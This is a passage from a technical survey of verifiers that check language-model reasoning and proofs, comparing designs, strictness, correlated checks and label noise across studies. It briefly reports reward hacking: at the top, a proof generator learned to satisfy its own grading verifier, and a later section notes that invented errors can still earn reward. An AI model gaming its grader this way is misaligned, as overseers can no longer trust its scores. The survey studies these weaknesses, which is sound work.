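| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The system's own verifier |
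| IMO shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Proofs improved with up to eight attempts | The system's own verifier |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score in the Putnam competition was 90. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because the generator had learned to satisfy the verifier that graded it.

The competition results are also encouraging evidence about the verifier. The proofs for all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other four problems the model usually identified real errors in its own proofs. But four failures are too few to estimate how often the verifier accepts a flawed proof.

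### What a reward for the verdict alone teaches

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons when choosing the better of two responses. Human experts had explained their choices, and GPT-5 divided each explanation into separate points. Each of the 19 tested models also listed its reasons, and the best model listed only about 40% of the experts' points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer points. One request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3 checked their lengths, while o3-mini praised the better response for its emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as having fewer than 100 characters.

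The researchers then trained models with two rewards. One depended only on the verdict, and the other multiplied that reward by a score for the reasons, which was higher when the model listed the experts' points first.

| Training reward | Experts' points matched | Same, on creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
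| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdict × reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The combined reward also improved the verdicts, raising the larger of two models' accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 75.7% to 82.0%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model's verdicts contradicted them. These results concern preferences, where a valid reason gets no credit if the experts didn't mention it, and the gain hardly carried over to creative writing, which the training data didn't cover. The results still support the basic argument for the product reward.

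Verdict-only training can still improve error detection in proofs. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained verifiers on 20,904 proofs labeled "correct" or "incorrect". It kept machine-written labels only if five judgments by three models agreed, and people checked samples from each source. The reward was 1 for the right verdict, so random guessing would earn it half the time. Some rewarded critiques were repetitive or ended in an abrupt verdict, and training made such text more common until the model broke down, often within 5 to 10 further steps.

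Two changes prevented this. A second language model withheld the reward from garbled critiques, which made up 0.6–2.0% of the output in one sample. The team also adjusted how training weights long and short critiques, because the usual weighting favoured short critiques that accept a proof without examining it, and the main alternative favoured padding.

On 238 human-labelled proofs, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter verifier and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion one. The published results by type of error imply that the smaller verifier still caught only 57% of flawed proofs, up from 44%, and wrongly rejected 9–10% of correct proofs both before and after. A language model screens the critiques for garbled text but doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent critique with an invented error still earns the reward.

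A similar experiment suggests that such gains may not reflect better mathematical checking. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on verdicts, and the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. But on problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise. They suspect that the verifier mainly learned to recognise careless style, such as missing justifications. Labels can reward such shortcuts. For example, one rule rejected every problem containing the word "triangle" and otherwise accepted only proofs containing a dashed line. On one set of proofs, it was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

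### Comparing critiques with expert notes

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, use a meta-verifier that has more to go on. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first fatal error in each proof and any minor errors before it, and explained them. A general language model then compares the verifier's critique with these notes and gives one of four rewards:

- 1.0 if the verdict is right and the critique finds every relevant error without inventing any important ones
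- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few minor false ones
- 0.5 if it rightly rejects the proof but misses the fatal error or relies on false ones
- 0 if the verdict is wrong.

Unlike the meta-verifier of Shao and colleagues, this scheme penalises missed errors as well as invented ones. It is also more lenient, because a right verdict for an entirely wrong reason still earns 0.5. The notes make the comparison easy, and the meta-verifier agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. But every training proof needs such notes, and the team collected about 2,000. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) makes reasons checkable in another way for images, by having the verifier draw a box around the flaw so that a fixed rule can assess it.

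The next table shows the effect of each part of the method on 94 proofs that the verifier had not seen in training. Each row adds to the method in the row above, except that the reward for verdict and reasons replaces the reward for the verdict alone.

| Version | Error recall | False alarm rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.6% | 23.9% | 61.5% |
| Reward for the verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% | 66.4% |
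| Reward for verdict and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% | 69.0% |
| More expert notes on difficult proofs | 79.8% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| About 1,200 repaired, correct proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% | 79.1% |
| Acceptance only if eight passes agree | 85.0% | 20.6% | 82.1% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons raised error recall by 4.8 points, a difference of fewer than five proofs. The largest improvement in balanced F1 came from adding correct proofs, because the difficult proofs chosen for expert marking were mostly flawed and had taught the verifier to reject too often. The final version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 70.6% as a prompted judge. The system gives its verifier a reference solution when one exists, so it may do worse on new questions without one.

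Kong and colleagues also tested general models on 888 proofs with expert notes. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when its reasons were graded too. The drop averaged 12.3 points across 11 models. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to correct advice.

### Strictness and unanimous acceptance

Strictness is a verifier's overall tendency to reject. In the same test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than Intern-S2-Preview, the smaller model that Kong and colleagues started from. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs and accepted 112 flawed ones, while Intern-S2-Preview rejected 17 sound proofs and accepted 251 flawed ones. In nearly all of its 95 wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors.

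Unanimous acceptance makes any verifier stricter. The system checks a proof k times and accepts it only if every pass does. If one pass has error recall r and false alarm rate f, and the passes are independent, then

share of flawed proofs accepted = (1 − r)^k

share of sound proofs rejected = 1 − (1 − f)^k

The table starts from the single-pass figures of Kong and colleagues, 77.0% and 18.6%.

| Passes | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
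|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| 2, if independent | 5.3% | 33.7% |
| 4, if independent | 0.3% | 56.1% |
| 8, if independent | 0.0008% | 80.7% |
| 8, measured | 15.0% | 20.6% |

Adding passes changed the rates of missed errors and rejected sound proofs only slightly, because the passes tend to make the same mistakes on the same proofs. Eight independent passes would have eliminated nearly all missed errors but rejected four in five sound proofs. If half of all proofs are sound, the chance that an accepted proof is sound rises from 78% with one pass to 84% with eight. With independent passes, it would have risen to more than 99.99%.

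### Why shared blind spots limit the gain

Some flawed proofs are harder for a verifier to catch than others. If the verifier misses the same 15% on every pass, and misses each of the rest 9.4% of the time on any one pass, then a single pass accepts 23% of flawed proofs. Requiring two passes to accept a proof lowers this to 15.8%, and adding more passes can't lower it below 15%. These rates are hypothetical, but they reproduce the measured figures, and under them the second pass brings most of the benefit.

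Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. If α is the chance that one pass accepts a particular flawed proof, the share of flawed proofs still accepted after k passes is the average of α^k over all of them. This is larger than the k-th power of the average α whenever α differs between proofs, because the flawed proofs that survive early passes are the ones most likely to survive later ones. In one simulated example, half of the proofs are sound, the verifier accepts every sound proof and 30% of flawed ones per pass, and two verdicts on the same flawed proof have a correlation of 0.3. After ten passes, 1.8% of accepted proofs are flawed, about 3,000 times as many as independence predicts. Extra passes can also eventually lower the share of sound proofs among those accepted, if sound proofs that almost always pass are rarer than flawed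 ones that almost always pass.

Han recommends making the checks more different from each other, for instance by using another family of models, other evidence or tools. Using other models helps less than one might hope. A standard formula converts k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Both studies concern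 panels that vote, but errors shared by all the judges would also get past a panel that must agree unanimously.

Passes can also differ in how much of the proof they examine. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, the source of the unanimous rule, describes a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With up to seven checks, GPT-5-mini's error recall on olympiad proofs rose from about two thirds to 84%, and its false alarm rate rose from 7.7% to 14.3%. Majority voting barely helped, because it discards errors that only a minority of passes find.

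Some of those false alarms were real errors that the human graders had missed. A manual review of 20 proofs that were labelled sound but rejected by GPT-5 found critical errors in nine and minor errors in another nine. Only two of the objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kong and colleagues, by contrast, found GPT-5.5 overly strict. The two findings are compatible if the graders differed in how careful they were or how many omitted details they tolerated. In either case, the false alarm rate depends partly on who decides which proofs are sound.

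### Adjusting strictness inside the model

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed how strict verifiers were without further training. They studied generative verifiers that write one paragraph about each step of a reasoning chain. They could detect a verifier's tendency to accept or reject a step from its internal state (the numbers it computes while reading and writing) at the paragraph break before that step's critique.

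To find this signal, they sampled 16 critiques of each of several hundred flawed chains and kept the chains where the verifier found the error in some critiques but accepted everything in others. They then subtracted the average internal state before a wrong acceptance from the average before a correct rejection. Adding this difference to the verifier's internal state at paragraph breaks made it stricter, and adding a corresponding difference from sound chains made it more lenient. On MATH problems, the best settings reduced wrong acceptances by 33.3% or wrong rejections by 56.5%, but reducing either kind of mistake made the other more common.

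Their full method therefore estimates first whether a chain is correct, then increases or reduces strictness accordingly. They tested it on *Hard2Verify* with a 20-billion-parameter verifier that had already had special training:

| Method | First error found | Sound chains accepted | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| Majority of eight critiques | 28.3% | 87.3% | 42.7% |
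| Adjusted strictness | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1% |

The adjusted verifier needed about a sixth as much computation as the eight critiques, but it still failed to find the first error in more than 60% of flawed chains.

The signal also affects how much a reader should trust a written critique. If the model leans towards a verdict before it writes about a step, the text may partly justify that verdict instead of leading to it. Zhou and colleagues saw this in failed critiques, which often repeated a wrong calculation instead of redoing it. After the adjustment, the critiques in their published examples recalculated the step and identified the mistake.

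## The four designs compared on mathematics and on fourteen subjects

Most of the studies described so far used different base models, training data and tests, so together they don't show which design works best. Lee and colleagues trained all four designs under common conditions, first on mathematics and then on fourteen subjects from law to engineering. In mathematics, their results mostly agree with earlier work. The process verifier beat the outcome verifier when both output a score directly. The generative verifiers, which write critiques, did better still. Across the fourteen subjects, the generative outcome verifier was clearly the best of the four, and the generative process verifier lost the advantage it had in mathematics.

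### How the comparison works

The four verifiers in each comparison start from the same base model, usually one of the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The discriminative verifiers learn directly from the labels. The generative verifiers learn from critiques by QwQ-32B, which wrote four for every training chain. Consensus filtering kept the critiques that matched the outcome label or, for the process verifier, every step label up to the first error.

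| | Mathematics | Fourteen subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Training chains | PRM800K | 84,098 chains for 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro |
| Source of step labels | People | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Outcome label is "correct" if | every step is correct | the answer matches the key |
| Main base models | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
| Critiques kept, outcome verifier | 34,286 | 171,780 |
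| Critiques kept, process verifier | 35,666 | 94,156 |
| Critiques averaged per chain in tests | 16 | 10 |

MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions with ten options each. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the training chains for it. These chains and their machine-generated step labels come from the work on *VersaPRM*, an earlier process verifier for many subjects. For testing, five generators with 3 to 70 billion parameters wrote chains for 2,063 other questions. Most results are means over five independent runs.

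The two columns differ in their labels as well as their subjects. Humans labelled the steps in the mathematics experiment, and a language model labelled them in the other. The outcome labels differ too. A chain like C would count as "wrong" in the mathematics experiment, because Lee and colleagues derived the outcome label from the step labels, but it would count as "correct" in the other. So if the ranking changes between the two experiments, the change of subject may not be the cause.

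### Results in mathematics

On *ProcessBench*, the verifiers predicted whether each solution's final answer was right. The discriminative process verifier beat the discriminative outcome verifier overall, although with the larger base model it did slightly worse on the two olympiad-level sets. The generative verifiers improved as they averaged more critiques. With only a few critiques, the generative process verifier could fall behind both discriminative ones. The generative outcome verifier usually beat the generative process verifier, with the largest gap on the olympiad problems.

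The ranking was similar for best-of-16 on GSM8K and MATH. The generative outcome verifier did slightly better than the generative process verifier, followed by the discriminative process verifier and then the discriminative outcome verifier. With the smaller base model, the discriminative outcome verifier did worse than majority vote.

So even in mathematics, judging each step helped only the verifiers that output a score directly. For verifiers that wrote critiques, judging the whole chain worked at least as well as judging each step.

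### Results across fourteen subjects

The table shows the share of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly with best-of-16, using 14-billion-parameter verifiers. The last column gives the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 chains had the right answer, which is the most any verifier could achieve.

| Generator | One chain | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative outcome | Generative process | Upper limit |
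|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4% | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The generative outcome verifier scored 2 to 5 points higher than the next best design with every generator, and it did not fall notably behind the other designs in any subject. The two discriminative verifiers scored nearly the same as each other, and with the strongest generator they barely improved on majority vote.

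Lee and colleagues describe the generative process verifier as "not competitive". That is true in comparison with the generative outcome verifier, but the comparison with the discriminative verifiers depends on the number of chains, as the averages over the five generators show:

| Chains | Majority vote | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
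|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.2% | 58.9% | 58.6% | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 62.5% | 62.1% | 64.2% | 60.9% |
| 8 | 58.0% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 63.5% |
| 16 | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

With 2 to 8 chains, the generative process verifier performs worst of the four. With 16, it matches the discriminative verifiers, and with chains from the two largest generators it beats them. On balance, its critiques bring no benefit over a direct score, although they take far more computation.

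The ranking doesn't seem to result from the choice of base model or from poor tuning. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with two 8-billion-parameter base models, one from outside the R1-Distill family. They also retrained the process verifiers with other settings. The best settings raised best-of-16 accuracy by half a point, far less than the gap to the generative outcome verifier.

### Other exams and single-subject training

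Lee and colleagues then tested the same verifiers on three exams the verifiers hadn't been trained on. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the generative outcome verifier again did best. On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exams), both generative verifiers clearly beat both discriminative ones. On these two exams, the generative outcome verifier did better than the generative process verifier with chains from SmolLM3-3B, and the two were about equal with chains from Gemma-2-9B.

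The medical and legal results cover only these two generators, because the other three did worse than random guessing on those exams. This is surprising for Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest of the five on MMLU-Pro. Badly formatted answers seem a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge, and they would be a reason to treat these two tests with caution.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much a verifier gains from training on other subjects. They trained each design on a single MMLU-Pro subject, tested it on that subject, and compared it with the version trained on all fourteen. The discriminative verifiers did much worse with single-subject training, and the outcome verifier declined slightly more than the process verifier. The generative verifiers declined little and sometimes improved.

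Lee and colleagues conclude that generative verifiers need less training data. Some subjects do have very little, with 81 training questions in history and 110 in computer science. But the generative verifiers also learned from critiques written by QwQ-32B, which contain knowledge that 0/1 labels don't. A developer with few labels and no strong model to write critiques might not see the same advantage.

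### Chains that recover from an error

Lee and colleagues offer several explanations for why process verifiers are weak outside mathematics. The first is self-correction. Suppose a chain D starts like chain B, with a conductor length of 30 m, but its third step corrects the length to 60 m and the rest matches chain A. Chain D gives good advice. A process verifier trained only up to the first error still gives step 2 a low score, and if a chain's score is the minimum of its step scores, the whole chain gets that low score. A generative process verifier that stops at step 2 never reaches the correction.

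To test this, Lee and colleagues took the 521 solutions in *ProcessBench* (15.3% of the total) that contain a flawed step but still end in the right answer. They call these "aha" chains. Both process verifiers did particularly badly on them. With a larger base model, the outcome verifiers improved but the process verifiers got worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger process verifiers more closely follow the assumption in their training data that every step after an error is wrong.

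The test can't establish this because the experts recruited by Zheng and colleagues marked only the first error in each solution and didn't record whether a later step corrected it. The 521 solutions therefore include both chains like D, which recover from an error, and chains like C, which reach the right answer by luck.

The metric has the same problem. Every solution in this set has a right answer, so if "right" is the positive class, as is usual, false positives are impossible. F1 then depends only on the share a of solutions that the verifier accepts:

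F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

Scores range from 0 for a verifier that finds the error in every solution to 100% for one that accepts everything. The lower scores of the larger process verifiers could simply mean that they found more errors. Telling the two explanations apart would require labels that record which chains really recover.

Later process verifiers keep the assumption. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats every partial chain that contains an error as wrong, whatever follows. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) says the labelling model should mark a step incorrect if the chain later repairs a flaw in it. This is the right label for step 2 of chain D, and it shows a reader where the chain went wrong. But a system that scores a chain by its worst step would still rank chain D below a chain with no visible error.

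### Whether outcome verifiers use the steps

An outcome verifier could also do well on these solutions by recognising the right answer to a familiar question and ignoring the reasoning. Lee and colleagues checked for this by keeping the last step of each solution and replacing the earlier ones with steps from other chains. F1 dropped sharply for both the discriminative and the generative outcome verifier, whereas it would hardly have changed if they had relied only on the answer. It dropped more with the 7-billion-parameter base model than with the smaller one, which suggests that larger verifiers rely more on the steps.

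This is good evidence that the steps affect the score, but much weaker evidence that outcome verifiers check them. Steps from another chain usually don't lead to the answer that follows, so a verifier can reject the text as incoherent without redoing any calculation. Chain C, by contrast, is coherent almost throughout. A stricter test would change one quantity, such as the conductor length, carry the change through the later steps and see whether the score falls.

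### Longer chains and the theorem

Process verifiers also have more chances to make a mistake on longer chains. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, and rejects a chain if it flags any step. It would reject about 10% of sound chains with 5 steps and 33% of those with 20.

Lee and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro chains into eight groups by length, from one or two steps up to 14 or more. As the chains got longer, the verdicts of both process verifiers became considerably less accurate compared with those of the outcome verifiers. The researchers also correlated the average number of steps in each subject with the verifier's improvement over majority vote.

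| Verifier | Correlation between chain length and improvement |
|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | 0.316 |
| Discriminative process | −0.058 |
| Generative outcome | 0.399 |
| Generative process | −0.608 |

With only fourteen subjects, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.5 in either direction. Only the generative process verifier's correlation is larger than that. For the discriminative process verifier, the comparison between subjects shows essentially no effect of length on answer selection.

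Lee and colleagues support the argument with a theorem. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct, given that all earlier steps are, and let r_t be the process verifier's estimate of it. The true probability that the whole chain of T steps is correct is the product of all the u_t, and the verifier's estimate is the product of all the r_t. The log-error is the difference between the logarithms of the two products, which is a sum over the steps:

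Δ = Σ (log r_t − log u_t), for t = 1 to T

Each term consists of an average error and a random part e_t. The average errors can only add to the expected square of Δ, so

E[Δ²] ≥ Var(Σ e_t) = Σ Var(e_t) + 2 Σ Cov(e_s, e_t), with the last sum over pairs s < t

The proof then makes three assumptions:

- The variances of the random parts average at least σ² per step.
- Random parts more than k steps apart are uncorrelated. For closer pairs, the covariance is no lower than −ρ, which limits how far neighbouring errors can cancel.
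- σ² is greater than 2kρ.

A chain has at most kT pairs of steps that are close enough to cancel, so

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

and the expected squared log-error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For a generative process verifier with one sampled critique, sampling adds a further variance τ² per step, and the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ)T. Lee and colleagues prove a similar result, under one more assumption, for the average over many critiques.

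For example, suppose the errors at different steps are independent and σ is 0.2, so each step's score is typically off by about 20%. The product is then typically off by a factor of at least 1.6 for a 5-step chain and 2.4 for a 20-step chain.

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem is less informative about the experiments than it seems, partly because of its comparison with outcome verifiers. Lee and colleagues bound the expected squared log-error of outcome verifiers by a constant that doesn't depend on chain length, but they do so by assuming that the variance has such a bound. The constant also includes the average error, and they don't show that this stays the same for longer chains. An outcome verifier might well make larger errors when reading 50 steps than when reading five, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

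The proof also multiplies the step scores, whereas the tested discriminative process verifier uses their minimum, as the evaluation command in Lee and colleagues' released code confirms. The tested generative process verifier uses the probability of a final "Yes". If accumulated errors in the product were the main problem, the minimum should do clearly better. In the best-of-16 results, the minimum and the product differ by less than half a point with every generator.

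The theorem also assumes that if the final step is correct, all earlier steps are correct. Chains C and D both violate this assumption, and so do all 521 solutions in the "aha" test, which make up 31% of the solutions with right answers in *ProcessBench*. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the chains that the argument about self-correction relies on.

It is also unclear where the randomness comes from in the discriminative case. A trained discriminative verifier always gives the same chain the same scores, so the variance for a given chain is zero unless it refers to differences between training runs. The October 2025 version of Lee and colleagues' paper required some variance at every step. The revised version requires it only on average, which allows for steps that are easy to judge but still doesn't explain the source of the randomness.

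Finally, best-of-N compares chains for the same question, so an error that multiplies all their scores by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, however large the error is. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a process verifier's score as a probability when a chain is long, but a weaker reason to expect worse answers.

### Noise in the step labels

The language model that labelled the steps for the fourteen subjects probably made more mistakes than the people who labelled PRM800K. To see how such mistakes affect training, Lee and colleagues flipped step labels in PRM800K, varying the share of training examples they altered and the probability of flipping each label within them. They then tested the resulting process verifiers on GSM8K. The discriminative verifier was highly sensitive to the flips, while the generative one was much more robust.

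Consensus filtering may explain part of the difference. If a flipped label marks a correct step as wrong, filtering removes critiques that judge the step correctly, because they no longer match the label, whereas the discriminative verifier learns from the flipped label. Lee and colleagues instead cite research suggesting that memorisation by language models can make random label noise act as a mild regulariser, which limits overfitting and so improves performance in mathematics.

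Like lucky guesses in outcome labels, randomly flipped labels probably do less damage than systematic mistakes. The instructions for labelling the MMLU-Pro steps could cause them, because they tell the model to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, for example because of detailed calculations. A correct but laborious calculation could therefore get the same label as an error, which makes it poor training data for a verifier of engineering advice.

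Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the labels by replacing about 60% of them with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash. With chains from Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the discriminative process verifier's best-of-16 accuracy from 65.6% to 66.6% and the generative one's from 64.3% to 64.8%. When choosing among only two or four chains, both did slightly worse than with the original labels. Either the new labels weren't much better, or noisy labels account for only a small part of the gap to the generative outcome verifier, which reached 70.0%.

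### How filtering removes long chains

If the generative process verifier tolerates label noise, its weakness on the fourteen subjects needs another explanation. Lee and colleagues examine consensus filtering as a possible explanation. The filter keeps a critique for the process verifier only if it agrees with the label at every step, which is less likely for longer chains. If a critique has an independent 90% chance of agreeing with each label, it has a 59% chance of passing the filter for a sound chain of 5 steps and a 12% chance for one of 20 steps.

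The filter for the outcome verifier kept 51.1% of the critiques, and the filter for the process verifier kept 28.0%. Lee and colleagues measured the effect on chain length with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps by which the lengths in one set of chains would have to change to match those in another. The table gives the distance between each training set and the test chains.

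| Data | Before filtering | Outcome verifier's critiques | Process verifier's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K and *ProcessBench* | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, all subjects | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, law | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, engineering | 1.2 | 3.6 | 12.7 |

Filtering brought the training chains closer in length to the test chains in PRM800K, but widened the difference in MMLU-Pro, most of all in engineering. Only 13.5% of the step-by-step critiques for engineering passed the filter, leaving about 3,300, compared with about 8,900 critiques for the outcome verifier. The process verifier was therefore trained on few long calculations of the kind it later had to evaluate.

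The shift for mathematics in MMLU-Pro is larger than the average for all fourteen subjects, so filtering removes long chains in mathematics too, not only in other subjects. The machine-made step labels, or the kind of chains in this dataset, seem to matter more than the subject.

Across the fourteen subjects, the generative process verifier's gain over majority vote tended to be smaller where the shift in length was larger, with a correlation of −0.625. The correlation was weak for the other three designs. But engineering and the sciences probably have both long chains and large shifts, so this result and the earlier correlation with chain length may reflect the same few subjects.

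Lee and colleagues tested the explanation by relaxing the filter, so that a critique no longer had to locate the same first error as the labels. The share of critiques kept rose from 28.0% to 45.5%, and the distance fell from 3.1 to 2.0 steps. Best-of-16 accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, and accuracy with two or four chains fell slightly. If the benefit were proportional to the reduction in distance, removing the whole shift would add about 1.6 points, less than a third of the gap to the generative outcome verifier. The new labels from Gemini also raised the share of critiques kept, to 44.0%, but slightly increased the distance.

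These results are also evidence against a simple lack of data as the cause of the generative process verifier's disadvantage. With the relaxed filter, it had nearly as many critiques as the outcome verifier but hardly improved. The filter distorts the training data, but the experiments leave most of the disadvantage unexplained.

### Choosing the right option and finding errors

Part of the disadvantage may come from the test. Lee and colleagues count a verifier as successful if it picks the right final option, or if its verdict matches whether the option is right. Chain C reaches the right answer despite a mistake in step 2, so a process verifier that correctly flags the mistake is marked wrong, while an outcome verifier that misses it gets credit.

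Rejecting chain C does less harm in best-of-N, because a good process verifier can still return the right answer if the 16 chains include one like A. If the generator wrote only chains like B and C, the process verifier has no sound chain to choose and may well return B, while an outcome verifier that accepts C is scored correct. This happens most often on hard questions, where few chains are sound.

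MMLU-Pro has no reliable step labels, so nobody knows how many of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's single chains are right 50.3% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions about guessing, with ten options, roughly 11% of those right answers come from unsound chains, though the true share could be higher. A fairly small number of such chains could affect the comparison, because the designs differ by only 2 to 5 points.

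The two experiments also used different outcome labels. In the fourteen-subject experiment, the outcome verifiers learned to predict whether the answer matches the key, which is exactly what the test measures, while the process verifiers learned to predict something else. In the mathematics experiment, the outcome labels required every step to be correct, so the outcome verifiers didn't have this advantage, and the discriminative process verifier beat its outcome counterpart. This difference in labels fits the change in ranking at least as well as the explanations based on length and noise, although Lee and colleagues didn't test it. It can't fully explain the change, because the generative outcome verifier was slightly ahead even in mathematics.

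A process verifier tuned for choosing answers can also end up judging the final answer more than the steps. Zhang and colleagues, who compared sources of step labels on mathematics, found that existing process verifiers often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step. If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, such a verifier works much like an outcome verifier.

The ranking can also change when the verifier's score serves as a training reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained generators on mathematics with several kinds of generative verifier, none of which needed an answer key. A verifier that wrote a critique of each step gave better results than one that judged only the outcome. Generators trained with the step-by-step verifier averaged 41.1% accuracy on three sets of problems, compared with 38% for those trained with rewards based on the known answers. Random rewards brought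 no improvement over the starting accuracy of 29.7%. These results are limited to mathematics, but they show that a generative process verifier isn't inherently weak.

Lee and colleagues tested one recipe for each design, and a different recipe could produce a better process verifier for many subjects and narrow the gap. *ContextPRM* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a process verifier to judge whether each step follows logically from its context, so that it relies less on knowledge of the subject.

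### Running time and the choice of a design

Lee and colleagues measured how long each verifier takes per chain on MMLU-Pro.

| Verifier | Seconds per chain |
|---|---|
| Discriminative outcome | 0.0005 |
| Discriminative process | 0.0005 |
| Generative outcome | 0.0571 |
| Generative process | 0.0306 |

The generative outcome verifier takes more than 100 times as long as a discriminative one. The generative process verifier is nearly twice as fast as the generative outcome verifier because it stops at the first error, but stopping there also makes it miss later corrections. All of these times are short for a person with one question, but they matter to a service that checks millions of chains or a developer who uses the verifier throughout reinforcement learning.

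The extra time can be worth it if generating chains takes a lot of compute. With all five generators, the generative outcome verifier chose better answers from 8 chains than either discriminative verifier chose from 16. It needed only 4 chains to do this with the 70-billion-parameter generator, but with the smaller generators, a discriminative verifier with 16 chains did better than the generative one with 4.

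Lee and colleagues turn their findings into recommendations:

| Situation | Recommended design |
|---|---|
| Short chains, clean step labels, little time | Discriminative process |
| Long chains or frequent self-correction | Generative outcome, or discriminative outcome if computation is limited |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Generative outcome |
| Very noisy labels | Either outcome verifier |
| Strict limits on time or computation | Either discriminative verifier |
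| Little training data | Either generative verifier |

They also recommend the generative outcome verifier when reliability matters most, especially in medicine and law, though they warn against using their models for real decisions there without further validation. The recommendation is well supported for a system that samples several answers to an exam question and has to return one. It doesn't extend to finding the wrong step in a single wiring plan, because none of the experiments on the fourteen subjects measured that.

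Lee and colleagues list further limits. They trained every verifier by imitation, without reinforcement learning, so their results don't cover verifiers rewarded for accurate critiques during training. They trained only a small set of weights added to each base model, which may have affected performance, although they expect the overall pattern to hold. None of the verifiers could run code or look anything up. Those abilities might have helped with engineering calculations and reduced the errors in the machine-made labels. In the October 2025 version, they also warned that the results may not apply to open-ended answers, since every task had an answer that a program could check. They dropped this warning from the revised version, but the exams they added also have known answers.

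## How far verifiers carry over to subjects they were not trained on

The verifiers in the fourteen-subject comparison had mostly trained on the subjects they were tested on, and the tests measured answer selection, so the results don't show whether a verifier trained on mathematics can find the wrong step in a chain about physics or logic. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using chains in which people had marked the first error. The best trained verifier it compared scored 37.4%, compared with 78.3% on the mathematics problems of *ProcessBench*.

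### Human-marked errors in science and logic

LSR-Ben contains 3,595 chains, about 400 for each of nine subjects. The questions in physics, chemistry, biology and computer science come from MMLU-Pro. The other five subjects are types of logical reasoning: deduction, induction, abduction (finding the cause that explains an observation), analogy and a mixture of types. Their questions come from existing datasets. Fifteen language models wrote the chains, about half of which are sound.

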